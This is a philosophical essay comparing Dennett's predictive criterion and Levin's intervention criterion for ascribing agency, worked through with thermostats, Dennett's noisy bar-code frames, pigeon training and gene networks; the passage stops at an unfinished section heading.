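# Prediction and intervention as criteria for ascribing agency

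## What it means to ascribe agency, and how predicting differs from intervening

To ascribe agency to something is to describe it as pursuing goals. We do this when we say that a chess program is trying to win, a bacterium is looking for sugar, or the cells of a cut flatworm are working to rebuild a head. People rarely object to such descriptions of a person or a dog, but they disagree about machines, plants and pieces of tissue. It is often unclear whether they disagree about how the thing behaves or about what would make the description correct.

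According to Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, philosophers of action have mostly taken for granted that a person is an agent and asked whether some stretch of behaviour is something she did or something that merely happened to her. Wong argues that for an unfamiliar system, one has to ask first whether it can act at all. Some researchers answer by looking for a required internal architecture, such as a faculty of reason or a central nervous system. Others go by behaviour, asking whether an observer can make sense of what the system does by treating it as an agent. Wong compares these researchers to field biologists who meet a new species, and adds that they may interact with the creature as well as watch it.

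Two well-known behavioural answers rely on a *goal-level model*, which describes a system by its aims and information, without its inner workings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) starts from systems whose behaviour one can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. His *True Believers* (1981) makes the stronger claim that a believer just is a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" when one treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett calls this treatment the *intentional stance*. Extending his claim from belief to agency gives the *predictive criterion*, under which a system counts as an agent to the degree that a goal-level model predicts its behaviour well relative to the resources the model requires.

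Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies regeneration, takes an engineering approach to agency. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) proposes testing experimentally which kind of intervention works best on a given system, along an "axis of persuadability" that runs from rewiring to rational argument. That part of his view, taken alone, gives the *intervention criterion*: a system counts as an agent to the degree that a goal-level model helps someone change its behaviour or find new ways to do so.

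### One thermostat, two descriptions

A *mechanism-level model* describes a system by its parts and how they act on one another. An old-fashioned thermostat, set to 20°C and wired to a heater, can be modelled this way. NREL, a US national laboratory for energy research, defines a thermostat as a "temperature-sensitive switch". Inside is a strip of two metals joined face to face. One metal shrinks more than the other as it cools, so the strip bends until it touches a contact and completes the heater's circuit. The heater warms the air, the air warms the strip, and the strip straightens and breaks the circuit. Turning the dial shifts the strip, which changes the temperature at which it meets the contact.

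The goal-level model is shorter. The thermostat aims at 20°C, its sensor gives it information about the room's temperature, and it runs the heater when that information indicates that the room is below 20°C. Its *set point* is 20°C, the value (or, in some systems, the whole pattern) that a self-correcting system returns to after a disturbance.

Thermostats are a common example in this literature, partly because they are so simple. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), ascribed just three beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. Dennett, "going along with the gag", grants it about half a dozen, but then removes most of their content because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Levin warns against attributing hopes and dreams to thermostats because this doesn't help predict or control them. The goal-level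 model here therefore attributes little to the thermostat, and the example doesn't require it to have an inner life.

The goal-level model is thin, but it applies unchanged to a digital thermostat, which has a chip and no metal strip. The mechanism-level model, which describes bending metals, is false of that thermostat, though it covers things the goal-level model leaves out, such as a corroded contact that sticks. The goal-level model also makes wrong predictions under some changes. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room. A system that aimed at 20°C and knew what its switch now did would leave the switch open on a cold day. The thermostat instead closes the switch and keeps it closed as the room gets colder.

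### Observing a value and setting it

Suppose an ordinary thermometer hangs on the same wall and someone keeps a log through the winter. The room is at 18°C in 30 out of 100 checks and at 21°C in the other 70, and both instruments work perfectly. Whenever the thermometer shows 18°C, the heater is on.

The usual notation for this is P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X. It is the share of cases with X that also have Y, so P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X). In the log, P(heater on | thermometer shows 18°C) = 0.30 / 0.30 = 1, so the thermometer predicts the heater perfectly.

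If someone presses an ice cube against the thermometer at randomly chosen moments, each time until it shows 18°C, the heater is unaffected. It is on in 30% of those moments, as it would have been without the ice. Causal modellers write P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y given that somebody has *set* X from outside. Here P(heater on | do(thermometer shows 18°C)) is 0.3, whereas the probability given that somebody merely sees the same reading is 1.

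The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an *intervention* as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the processes governing the other variables alone. One writes down an equation for each variable that has causes in the model, and to intervene on a variable one strikes out its equation and puts the chosen value in its place. For a single moment in the life of the thermostat three equations will do (the heater's effect on the room comes later, so a full model would also need time steps):

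- Thermometer = Room
- Sensor = Room
- Heater = on if Sensor is below Dial, otherwise off

The ice cube replaces the top line with "Thermometer = 18". Since the thermometer appears in no other line, nothing else changes. Philosophers usually make the point with a barometer, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and also brings the storm, so a falling reading is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one. Woodward (2007) builds an account of causation on this difference, in which X causes Y when some possible intervention that changes X would leave X and Y correlated.

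Unlike the thermometer, the sensor affects the heater. If someone warms the sensor by hand to 21°C, the heater turns off, whatever the room's temperature. Finding the sensor at 21°C and setting it to 21°C therefore lead to the same forecast for the heater but opposite forecasts for the room. Someone who *finds* the sensor at 21°C should expect a warm room, while someone who *holds* it there on a January evening should expect the room to keep getting colder, because the heater will stay off.

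In the winter's log, the thermometer and the sensor always agree, so an observer with only the log could write two goal-level models of the thermostat, one in which its information comes from the sensor and one in which it comes from the thermometer. Both would predict the heater perfectly as long as nobody interfered. Holding an ice cube against the sensor alone would show within a minute which model is right, because the heater would turn on only if the thermostat relies on the sensor.

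A defender of the predictive criterion can fairly reply that saying what the heater will do when someone ices the thermometer is also a prediction, and that a good goal-level model ought to get it right. The predictive criterion can therefore cover P(Y | do(X)) as well as P(Y | X), and limiting it to passive observation makes it weaker than it needs to be. But a person can predict the result of every intervention put to her and still be no help in thinking of one, or in finding one she has the resources to carry out. If the intervention criterion adds anything, it must be this help in finding interventions.

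### The window, the dial and the lamp

"Intervention" covers several different things one might do to a thermostat, and arguments about agency often slide from one to another.

Suppose a visitor finds the room at 20°C every time she looks. A thermostat could be responsible, or thick walls and mild weather. A thermos flask also keeps its contents at a steady temperature, and as Levin remarks, no model of what a thermos knows improves on thermodynamics. To test the room, she opens a window on a cold day. Without a thermostat, the temperature drops and stays down. With one, it drops, the heater comes on, and the temperature climbs back to about 20°C if the heater is strong enough. This is a *diagnostic perturbation*, an intervention on the surroundings or the body that shows whether the system compensates. If the temperature recovers, there is probably a set point, and she knows roughly where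 it lies. Opening the window doesn't change what the system works towards, and when she shuts it everything goes on as before. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a marble in a bowl also rolls back when pushed, and few people would say the marble has a goal.

Turning the dial to 23°C is *goal editing*, an intervention that changes the state the system works towards without changing the rest of its machinery. One turn of the dial saves a person from standing by the heater all day, switching it on and off as the weather changes. Levin distinguishes systems with set points by how they can be controlled. A person has to know how to read and rewrite the set point, but need not know how the system will reach it.

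An observer who knows only a room's temperature can confuse a lowered thermostat with an open window. If the room is at 17°C and the heater is running at full power, someone has left a window open, but if the heater is off, someone has turned the thermostat down. *Variable setpoint as a relaxing component in physiological control* (2017) quotes a similar warning by the physiologists Woods and Ramsay that a change in a regulated quantity may be a deviation forced by an outside disturbance or a move to a new level that the body now defends. Fever is the standard example of such a move. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction*, which is written for medical teachers, explains that the body still detects and corrects deviations during a fever, but around a different target, which is why a patient whose temperature is already above normal can shiver.

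A household thermostat displays its set point, but living things don't display theirs, and a quantity that stays steady in them may not have a set point at all. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points*, a 2018 physiology paper, disputes that blood calcium and blood glucose have set points, though both are textbook examples of regulation.

Suppose a landlord has locked a thermostat's dial at 20°C behind a plastic cover, and a tenant wants the room cooler. She can't change the target, but if the thermostat acts on information about the room, giving it false information should work just as well. She puts a lamp next to it, the sensor warms past 20°C, the heater stays off, and the room cools. We know the trick is physically sound because householders do it by accident. CBS News' *Don't Place Lamps Or Televisions Near Thermostat* warns that heat from these appliances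 can make the air conditioning run longer than necessary, and Save on Energy's *The best thermostat placement for energy efficiency* blames sunlight and air vents for "false readings" that turn on heating and cooling unnecessarily. The instructions for one electric blanket went further and explained that a control left on a cold window sill would "think" the whole room was cold and overheat the bed.

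The lamp is a *novel intervention* if the tenant thought of it because she had the goal-level model in mind. Novelty therefore depends on how someone came up with the idea, and the same lamp in the same place would not be novel for a tenant who had read the advice on lamps and televisions. Goal editing requires no such discovery. For example, a toddler who twists the dial edits the goal without having any model.

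It is hard to credit the goal-level model with the lamp intervention, because an electrician who has never thought of a thermostat as aiming at anything could think of it just as fast. She knows that the strip bends with the heat of the air right around it. She can also find interventions that the tenant probably would not, such as slipping a piece of card between the strip and the contact. Dennett concedes as much when he describes talk of a thermostat's beliefs as a handy crutch for people of limited mechanical aptitude, which engineers can do without.

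Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that talk of wants and thoughts is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that no single mechanistic account covers. An animal that gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, meets this condition, but one that waves its tentacles whenever it detects one particular chemical does not. On Bennett's view, a thermostat doesn't meet it either.

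We can learn from Bennett's cut-off without accepting it. An intervention that works is weak evidence for the goal-level model that led an investigator to it if a mechanism-level model would have led her there with the same effort. We should therefore measure how much better or more easily she predicts and intervenes with the goal-level model than with the best mechanism-level model she could have obtained for the same effort. For the thermostat, the advantage is small for both prediction and intervention, at least for anyone who has looked inside it.

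### Whether the criteria can come apart

Dennett and Levin contrast prediction with intervention less sharply than their definitions do. Levin calls his view a variant of the intentional stance and usually mentions "prediction and control" together. Dennett, while arguing about prediction, mentions that the stance helps people design better animal traps. McCarthy had already included both criteria, writing that ascribing mental qualities to a machine is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it.

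The choice between the two criteria matters little unless a system can meet one and fail the other. The thermostat doesn't show whether this is possible, since it does about equally well on both. A system would meet only the predictive criterion if anyone could name its goal and forecast its behaviour from it, but knowing the goal gave nobody a new or easier way to change that behaviour. It would meet only the intervention criterion if people could steer it to a chosen end by acting on its goal, but couldn't use the goal-level model to predict in any detail what it would do on the way.

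## Dennett's predictive test

To find a system that meets one criterion and fails the other, we first have to know what each requires. In *True Believers*, Dennett sets out a procedure for making goal-level predictions but says less about how good they have to be. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he takes up that question using a picture of black and white bars.

### From beliefs and desires to a forecast

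The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. She predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires if those beliefs are true, and then compares the prediction with what it does.

One of Dennett's examples is a chess program. Suppose you have left a knight where the program could take it, but doing so would lead it to lose its rook. The program has the position and searches several moves ahead, so it ought to know this. Its purpose is to win, so it ought to want to keep the rook. You therefore predict that it will not take the knight.

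The "ought" matters because almost any behaviour would be rational given some combination of beliefs and desires. If the program takes the knight after all, someone could say it wanted to lose. Dennett limits such after-the-fact explanations with default rules, which settle most of the beliefs and desires before anyone observes the behaviour.

The predictor starts by assuming that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience so far. This attributes slightly too many beliefs to people, since they forget things, and it leaves out their false beliefs. Dennett allows the predictor to attribute false beliefs, but each requires an explanation of how it arose, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool correctly believes that she is in a bar and that she seems to see a snake.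 The default desires for people are for things such as survival, food and comfort, and for whatever they believe will get them those things. A bizarre or harmful desire also requires an explanation of how it arose. The predictor assumes at first that the system is perfectly rational and lowers her estimate where necessary.

These histories can become far-fetched. Dennett imagines someone defending a bad interpretation of a woman with a gun by saying that she didn't think it was loaded, because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, because of some fantasy, and so on. The defender can always add another clause, but by then he is no longer predicting anything.

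The defaults work best when we already know the system's purpose, as we do for a chess program, which has a designer, or for people, whose needs are familiar. Nobody knows the goals of a flatworm fragment in advance, so an observer has to guess the goal from some of the behaviour and test the guess on the rest.

Even with the right goal, the predictions are often imprecise. Dennett says that in chess the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves. No one can use it to predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, although it may support a confident prediction that he won't buy utilities today.

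### Three stances and what they cost

Dennett describes two alternatives to the intentional stance for predicting what a system will do. A person taking the *physical stance* predicts from what the system is made of, what acts on it and the laws of physics, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. A person taking the *design stance* ignores the material and assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell from looking at an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

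The stance that takes the least work to apply depends on the system and on what has happened to it. The design stance lets a predictor tell at a glance what the alarm clock will do when it is in working order, but Dennett says the predictor has to go back to physics if someone pumps it full of liquid helium. When a person sees a brick flying at his head, the intentional stance takes far less work than physics. Anyone can predict that he will duck, and nobody could do so by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles. In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett ranks physical predictions as the most powerful, followed by design predictions and then intentional ones. The more powerful methods, however, usually require far too much computation and carry over less well from one system to another.

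The trade-off is easiest to see in the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on. Otherwise, it will be off. This rule is the grid's entire physics, so anyone who applies it can predict the grid's behaviour without error.

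Some shapes in the grid travel across it, and in principle one could build a general-purpose computer out of them. By one estimate, a self-copying version would need about ten trillion cells. Dennett imagines such a machine playing chess against itself. A person who knows which shapes stand for which moves can work out White's best move and predict that the machine will make it, instead of calculating the state of trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps. This prediction can be wrong, because the program may play badly or a stray shape may drift in and wreck the machine mid-game.

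These comparisons make the intentional stance look slightly better than it is, because predicting behavior from physics takes so much work. The comparison with the design stance is often closer. For a thermostat, the rule "It turns the heater on below the number on the dial" is no harder to use than a description of its beliefs and desires, and gives the same predictions.

### How much error a pattern can bear

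Predictions can be useful even if they sometimes fail, and Dennett uses six frames of printed dots to illustrate how often they can fail and still be useful. He had a computer print the frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black squares. The program added noise by flipping some dots to the wrong colour. *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons, 2019) recreates the frames and gives their noise ratios, which run from 1% in frame D, where the squares are almost perfect, to 50% in frame F, where nobody can see them.

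Sending one of these frames dot by dot takes 900 bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if there is some shorter description of the data. He takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random when nothing much shorter than the series itself will specify it. Frame D can be described more briefly as ten black, ten white and so on, with a list of exceptions.

Dennett gives no totals, but we can work them out. Picking out one dot among 900 takes 10 bits, so listing frame D's nine or so exceptions takes about 90 bits. At 10% noise the list takes 900 bits, as many as recording every dot directly. A better code makes use of most dots being right. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, the best code uses on average H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits per dot. Both columns of bit counts below leave out the description of the bars.

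| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots (about) | Plain list of exceptions | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 bits | 823 bits |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

In frame E the best code saves only 77 bits, from which the length of the description of the bars must be subtracted. On the evidence of one frame, it is a close call whether the bars are real. But Dennett treats each frame as a small part of a much larger body of data. The bars need to be described only once, while the saving grows with every further dot. So a goal-level model with a high error rate can still be worth using if it applies to enough cases. This gives a definite sense to the demand in *True Believers* that predictions be voluminous as well as reliable.

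Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, writes the same trade-off as a sum. The total cost of a model M for data D is L(M) + L(D|M), the length of the model plus the length of the corrections it needs. His example is the string 0110111001101110. To keep it simple, he charges one bit per error and nothing for the instruction to repeat:

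- Repeating 01 eight times costs 2 bits and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12.
- Repeating 01101111 twice costs 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10.
- Copying out the whole string costs 16 bits and gets nothing wrong.

Of these models, he prefers the one with two errors. But the string is 01101110 written twice, and he doesn't list that model, which takes 8 bits and makes no errors. The omission doesn't affect his argument, but it shows that such comparisons rank only the models somebody has thought of. By contrast, Dennett's definition counts a pattern as real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone can find it. No general method can find the shortest description of every string, so an investigator who has failed to find a good goal-level model of a piece of tissue has only weak evidence that there isn't one.

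### Why two observers may prefer different patterns

Two people with the same data can reasonably want different descriptions of it. Someone who needs an exact copy of frame A has to list the exceptions, but "bar code with 25% noise" is enough for deciding how far to trust the bars, and for many purposes "bar code" is enough.

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the plain bar code at the noise level of frame E, so he is wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown's pattern is much more complicated, but he is wrong only 5% of the time, and he tells Jones that the simple pattern is a mere appearance. Jones answers that he is making just as much money.

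Jones could well do better than Brown. On even-money bets of one dollar, Jones gains 34 cents per bet on average and Brown gains 90, so Jones earns more if he can place three bets in the time Brown takes to work out one. Which pattern is better for someone depends on how much calculation she can do, how quickly she needs an answer and how dangerous a mistake would be. Both patterns are real, because someone betting on an illusory pattern would go broke.

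Dennett then applies the argument to people, where it is harder to accept. Jones and Brown now have rival interpretations of a woman, Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones doesn't. If she kills herself, Dennett says, Jones may treat it as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Their records could be equally good in the long run, and no deeper fact would determine which of them has described her real beliefs.

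A count of correct predictions that gives a suicide the same weight as a dinner order is useless to anyone who might help Ella. Dennett can avoid this result, since he already lets the danger of an error affect the choice of pattern. But then the choice depends partly on what the observer could do with a warning, which a plain count leaves out.

The frames can also mislead us about where a pattern comes from. The program began with perfect bars and then added noise. Brons points out that beliefs have no such clean original, and that the pattern is an idealization of something noisy that comes first. Dennett made another set of frames to show how this can happen. He sprinkled black dots most thickly around five positions, then had a program place a window three dots high at random spots and change the dots inside it to the majority colour. Fairly sharp edges appeared although nobody had drawn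 any, and "bar code" is a good description of these frames too. Similarly, a goal-level model may predict a system well even if no part of the system stores the goal. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to edit the goal, because good predictions alone don't show where it is stored, or whether it is stored at all.

### The lectern and the Martian

Dennett himself raises the objection that if successful prediction is enough for agency, a lectern seems to qualify as an agent. If we treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, we would predict that it stays where it is, and it always does.

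Dennett replies that ascribing a belief and a desire to the lectern gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the belief and desire to fit. The model "it stays where it is" already makes no errors, so adding a belief and a desire increases its description length and can't make it more accurate. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse defends a related principle in *Really Real Patterns* (2021). In the Santa Fe Institute's summary, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

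The reply excludes the lectern, but it seems to make agency depend on the observer. An engineer already knows what a thermostat will do and a novice doesn't, so the thermostat would have beliefs for the novice but not for the engineer. Dennett calls such a result intolerable. He answers that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact.

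Dennett needs more than predictive success, because treating a lectern as an agent that wants to stay where it is predicts its behavior perfectly. The lectern is ruled out because a model without goals predicts it just as well using fewer resources. The objective fact therefore has to be how many resources the best goal-based model saves over such a rival at a given error rate. That amount doesn't depend on how clever the observer is, though people still have to agree on which resources to count.

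A cruder test, which Dennett doesn't use in *True Believers*, is to carry the lectern out into the corridor. An agent that wanted to be at the front of the lecture room would resist or try to get back, but the lectern stays in the corridor. A stubborn defender of the lectern's agency could say that it now takes the corridor for the centre of civilization, but he would then be in the same position as the man with the chocolates.

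The philosopher Robert Nozick worried that a clever enough observer might not need the intentional stance even to predict people. He imagined Martians who know the position of every particle and can calculate the closing Dow Jones average days in advance without ascribing beliefs to anyone. We would be to them as thermostats are to engineers. If they can predict us without ascribing beliefs and desires, perhaps we have them only relative to observers as limited as ourselves.

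Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone and his vocal cords will vibrate. If that is all they see, they don't know that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order with much the same effect on the market. They are like someone who can describe one spark plug in complete detail but doesn't realize that a different device would work in the same socket.

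Dennett adds a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They overhear Mrs Gardner telling her husband on the telephone to pick up some wine on his way home with the boss. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will pull up and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate what happens at every junction on the route, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to him. When Dennett gave this argument in Oxford, a member of the audience objected that the Martian could also have calculated the Earthling's prediction, and so wouldn't be surprised by it. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that something with so little information about the car had produced a true sentence about it.

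The baffled Martian is entertaining, but the stockbroker example makes the better argument. The Martian predicts everything correctly, and he could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used his other hand or sent a telegram. He lacks the one short statement that covers all these cases, but he doesn't need it, so one might ask why he counts as missing a fact. *Real Patterns* gives the best answer, which is that the existence of a shorter description is a fact about the data, even for an observer who can do without that description.

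### Whether watching is enough

So far, the predictor has mostly observed without intervening. Jones and Brown, for example, bet on the next dot without touching the printer. Dennett also treats prediction as central. He grants that people want more from one another than predictions, but argues that our ability to interpret what people do depends on our ability to predict it.

Yet the reply to Nozick concerns what the market would have done if the order had come in some other way, and a record of actual events doesn't contain that. *True Believers* also goes beyond the record with its example of a US secretary of state who announces that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like it had ever happened, but Dennett thinks we could predict much of what would follow: the president would consult the cabinet and suspend the secretary, and then there would be a news conference, editorials and letters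 to the editor.

Dennett relies even more on changed surroundings when he explains how people differ from thermostats. A thermostat moved from a boiler to a water tank or a train will regulate the water level or the speed just as well, without registering any difference. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognize shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. The more connections it has, the harder it is to move it to another job without its reacting to the change. Unlike the simple thermostat, the richer system adjusts to new surroundings, though someone who only watched it in one room might not find that out.

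Dennett links prediction to intervention most explicitly in a footnote to *Real Patterns*, written for readers who thought his view left beliefs with no causal power. He says that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the kind he describes has thereby found a causal power, which one can test by "standard empirical methods of variable manipulation". His example is a sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window. One could put the sign up in New York and in Tokyo and compare the crowds, or keep the message and change the colour and lettering. He expects changes in the meaning people can read off the sign to predict the crowds better than changes in its appearance.

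The proposed experiment is good, but "thereby" isn't justified. The winter's log also fitted a model in which the thermostat relied on the wall thermometer, yet icing that thermometer had no effect on the heater. A predictive pattern gives us reason to look for a causal power, but we need the manipulation to find out whether there is one.

Neither *True Believers* nor *Real Patterns* explicitly requires goal-level predictions to hold in new circumstances, but the procedure makes little sense without that requirement. The predictor derives a system's beliefs from its situation, so she can ask what it would believe in a different situation and what it would then do. If her model worked only in conditions she had already seen, it would be no better than the story about the lectern.

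The rule can't cover every possible change. People get tired, forget things and break down, and Dennett accepts that the stance then stops working, just as a wiring diagram no longer describes an amplifier that has partly melted. So someone has to say beforehand which changes count as new circumstances and which count as damage. Otherwise a defender can dismiss every failed prediction as the result of damage. In the case of the thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room, the goal-level model has failed if the alteration counts as a new circumstance, but not if it counts as damage. Dennett doesn't say how to draw this line, but anyone defining a formal measure of predictive fit has to draw it explicitly.

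If the predictions must hold under changes, a passive record is rarely enough to show that a system meets the predictive criterion. Someone has to make the changes, as Dennett later advised in suggesting that people induce mistakes in a system, or find cases where they happened by chance. This requirement also brings the criterion closer to Levin's, because if a model correctly predicts the effects of changes, people can use it to bring those effects about.

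A model can still do well on one criterion and badly on the other. Suppose a goal-level model predicts that none of a hundred possible changes to a system will have any effect. Ninety-nine of them have none, but the hundredth would do exactly what an investigator wants. The model is right 99% of the time, but if she relies on it, she won't try the only change worth making. Another model could be wrong about most of the hundred changes and still let her go directly to the useful one.

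Dennett applied something like the investigator's standard to philosophical theories rather than to agents. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) discusses Cog, a humanoid robot that a team at MIT was building, and asks what a philosopher's account of perception could offer the engineers. He writes that any advice should either rule out something they might have tried or "rule something in that they might otherwise have overlooked".

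## Levin's engineering test

When Dennett wrote about Cog, he wanted philosophers to point engineers to options they might have overlooked. Levin expects claims about agency to help in a similar way. In his TAME framework (*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*), investigators determine how much agency a system has by experiment. They try several ways of getting the system to do what they want, and compare what each achieves with the effort it takes.

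### Choosing among ways of relating to a system

According to Levin, "the ratio of prediction and control vs. effort and knowledge" reveals where a system lies on the axis of persuadability. An investigator who wants to change a system's behavior might rewire it, reset its target, train it or reason with it. She tries each method and notes how well she can then predict and control the system, how much work it took, and how much she had to know beforehand. The method with the best ratio determines the system's place on the axis, regardless of what the system is made of or whether it evolved or was built. That place may change if someone invents a better tool.

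The size of the ratio doesn't measure how much agency a system has. Turning one screw may correct a slow clock, which is a large effect for little effort, but the clock still belongs at the low end of the spectrum because the method that worked was a mechanical adjustment. The ratio is for comparing methods on a single system, and the system's place on the spectrum depends on which kind of method has the best ratio. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, describes persuadability more simply, as how much effort it takes to induce a particular behaviour. By that measure alone, a light switch would be highly persuadable. Stepney avoids this problem by describing the spectrum as running from full low-level control to high-level instruction.

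Levin illustrates the axis with four classes of system. To change a mechanical clock (class A), an experimenter has to know a lot about its workings. To change a thermostat or another simple self-correcting circuit (class B), she has to know how to read and rewrite the set point. An animal that learns (class C) revises its own goals in response to the rewards and punishments she provides. People (class D) may change their plans and values when they hear a good argument. Levin doesn't say what the experimenter has to know about them, but presumably she has to know which reasons they would accept, which may be a lot to know even though none of it is about neurons. So she needs to know less about the mechanism further along the axis, but not necessarily less in total.

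TAME combines Dennett's interest in prediction with an interest in control. Levin, who calls his approach "a variant of Dennett's Intentional Stance", tells experimenters to look for "the most efficient prediction and control". He says that the axis of persuadability is more explicit than Dennett's stance about the "functional engineering approaches needed to implement prediction and control in practice". In *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, Bongard and Levin (2023) apply the same two criteria to the question of whether living things are computers. They propose that anything is a computer in a given context to the degree that treating it as one lets an observer predict and control it "better than any competing metaphors". None of these passages explains what to do when one method gives better predictions and another gives better control.

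### Leaving the work to the pigeon

Levin asks how someone might get a pigeon to distinguish videos of dance from videos of martial arts. Working from the bottom up, she would have to read the visual signals from the bird's neurons, sort the videos correctly, and then drive other neurons to make the bird walk to a button and peck it. Levin doubts that anyone will manage this in our lifetimes. But she can simply train the pigeon, which Levin calls *offloading* because the trainer leaves most of the computation to the bird.

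Qadri, Sayde and Cook (2014) carried out this kind of training in *Discrimination of Complex Human Behavior by Pigeons (Columba livia) and Humans*. They showed four pigeons 20-second videos of a digital human figure performing either Indian dance or martial arts. Two birds could earn grain by pecking at the dancing, and the other two by pecking at the fighting. Each peck at the wrong kind of video added half a second of darkness after it ended. Each session had 96 trials, half with videos and half with still frames. Every bird showed clear signs of learning by the third session. After 20 sessions, the birds could also sort dances and fights they had never seen. This ability to generalize is a large part of what the trainer gains, because someone who wired in a response to each video would have to start again with every new one.

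The researchers could teach the pigeons to sort the videos without knowing which features the birds used. By comparing videos with stills, they found that the pigeons relied on both poses and movement and did better when they could see movement.

Levin exaggerates when he says that people have trained animals for millennia without knowing anything about what is in their heads. Offloading reduces the trainer's work, but the trainer still has to know what the animal will work for and what it can perceive. Qadri and colleagues had to consider whether a pigeon sees a video as smooth motion or as flicker, and their four birds had already learned to tell apart the movements of digital animals. Training can also be slow. In *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, pigeons learned to sort ultrasound videos of the heart, and even the fastest bird needed 42 daily sessions.

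Training also works without much of a goal-level model. A strict behaviourist could design the same sessions from the principle that animals repeat what gets them food, without mentioning the pigeon's beliefs or desires. The experiment is good evidence that pigeons learn from rewards, which is what class C requires, but weaker evidence that a trainer benefits from ascribing beliefs and desires to them.

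### Why a thermos doesn't qualify

Levin remarks that a model of what a thermos knows adds nothing to the thermodynamic explanation. This applies to control as well as prediction, since Levin also asks whether such a model would help anyone "build better thermoses".

We can explain the flask's behaviour using only the principle that heat flows from warmer things to cooler ones and the fact that the walls slow this flow in both directions. Hot coffee and iced tea will therefore both reach room temperature eventually, which we would not expect if the flask were trying to keep them hot or cold. A manufacturer can also use the principle to see that removing the air between the walls and improving the lid would make the flask work better, whereas the idea that the flask wants to keep coffee hot doesn't suggest any improvements.

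Levin contrasts the thermos with a living mouse at the top of a hill. We can't predict where the mouse will go from Newton's laws alone, so we need a model of how it navigates and what it is trying to reach.

### Attributing too little agency

Levin thinks biologists worry too much about attributing agency where there is none. He blames a tradition that includes Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology against explaining behaviour by a higher mental capacity when a lower one will do. In his view, this caution leads to Type 2 errors, which means missing something that is there, and these errors carry "a huge opportunity cost" for medicine and engineering. In Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, he writes that "under-estimating agency is as bad as overestimating it".

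One of Levin's examples is the gene regulatory network, a set of genes that switch one another on and off. Biologists often assume that they can change what such a network does only by changing its hardware, for instance by adding or removing genes. Someone who suspected that the network could learn would instead try training it with combinations of stimuli, which an investigator who had ruled out learning would have no reason to do. Levin cites analyses of models of these networks that found associative learning and several other kinds. He suggests that doctors might exploit this learning by giving drugs in timed pulses.

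We can add, in Levin's favour, that attributing too much agency is often easier to discover than attributing too little. Anyone who tries to reason with a clock soon finds out that it doesn't work, but someone who never tries to train a gene network gets no sign that training would have worked. This gives us a reason to test more hypotheses about agency, but no reason to believe them. Suppose an experiment takes ten days and has a 2% chance of saving a thousand days of later work. The expected saving is 20 days, so the experiment is worth doing even though the hypothesis behind it is probably false.

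The argument also doesn't show that the two errors are equally bad, and no number of laboratory tests would expose some over-attributions. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept traditionally used to talk about people. He worries that applying it to all of biology would imply that all life has a kind of hidden self-awareness. An engineer could wrongly assume such self-awareness and still choose the right drug.

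### One dial setting or 288 decisions

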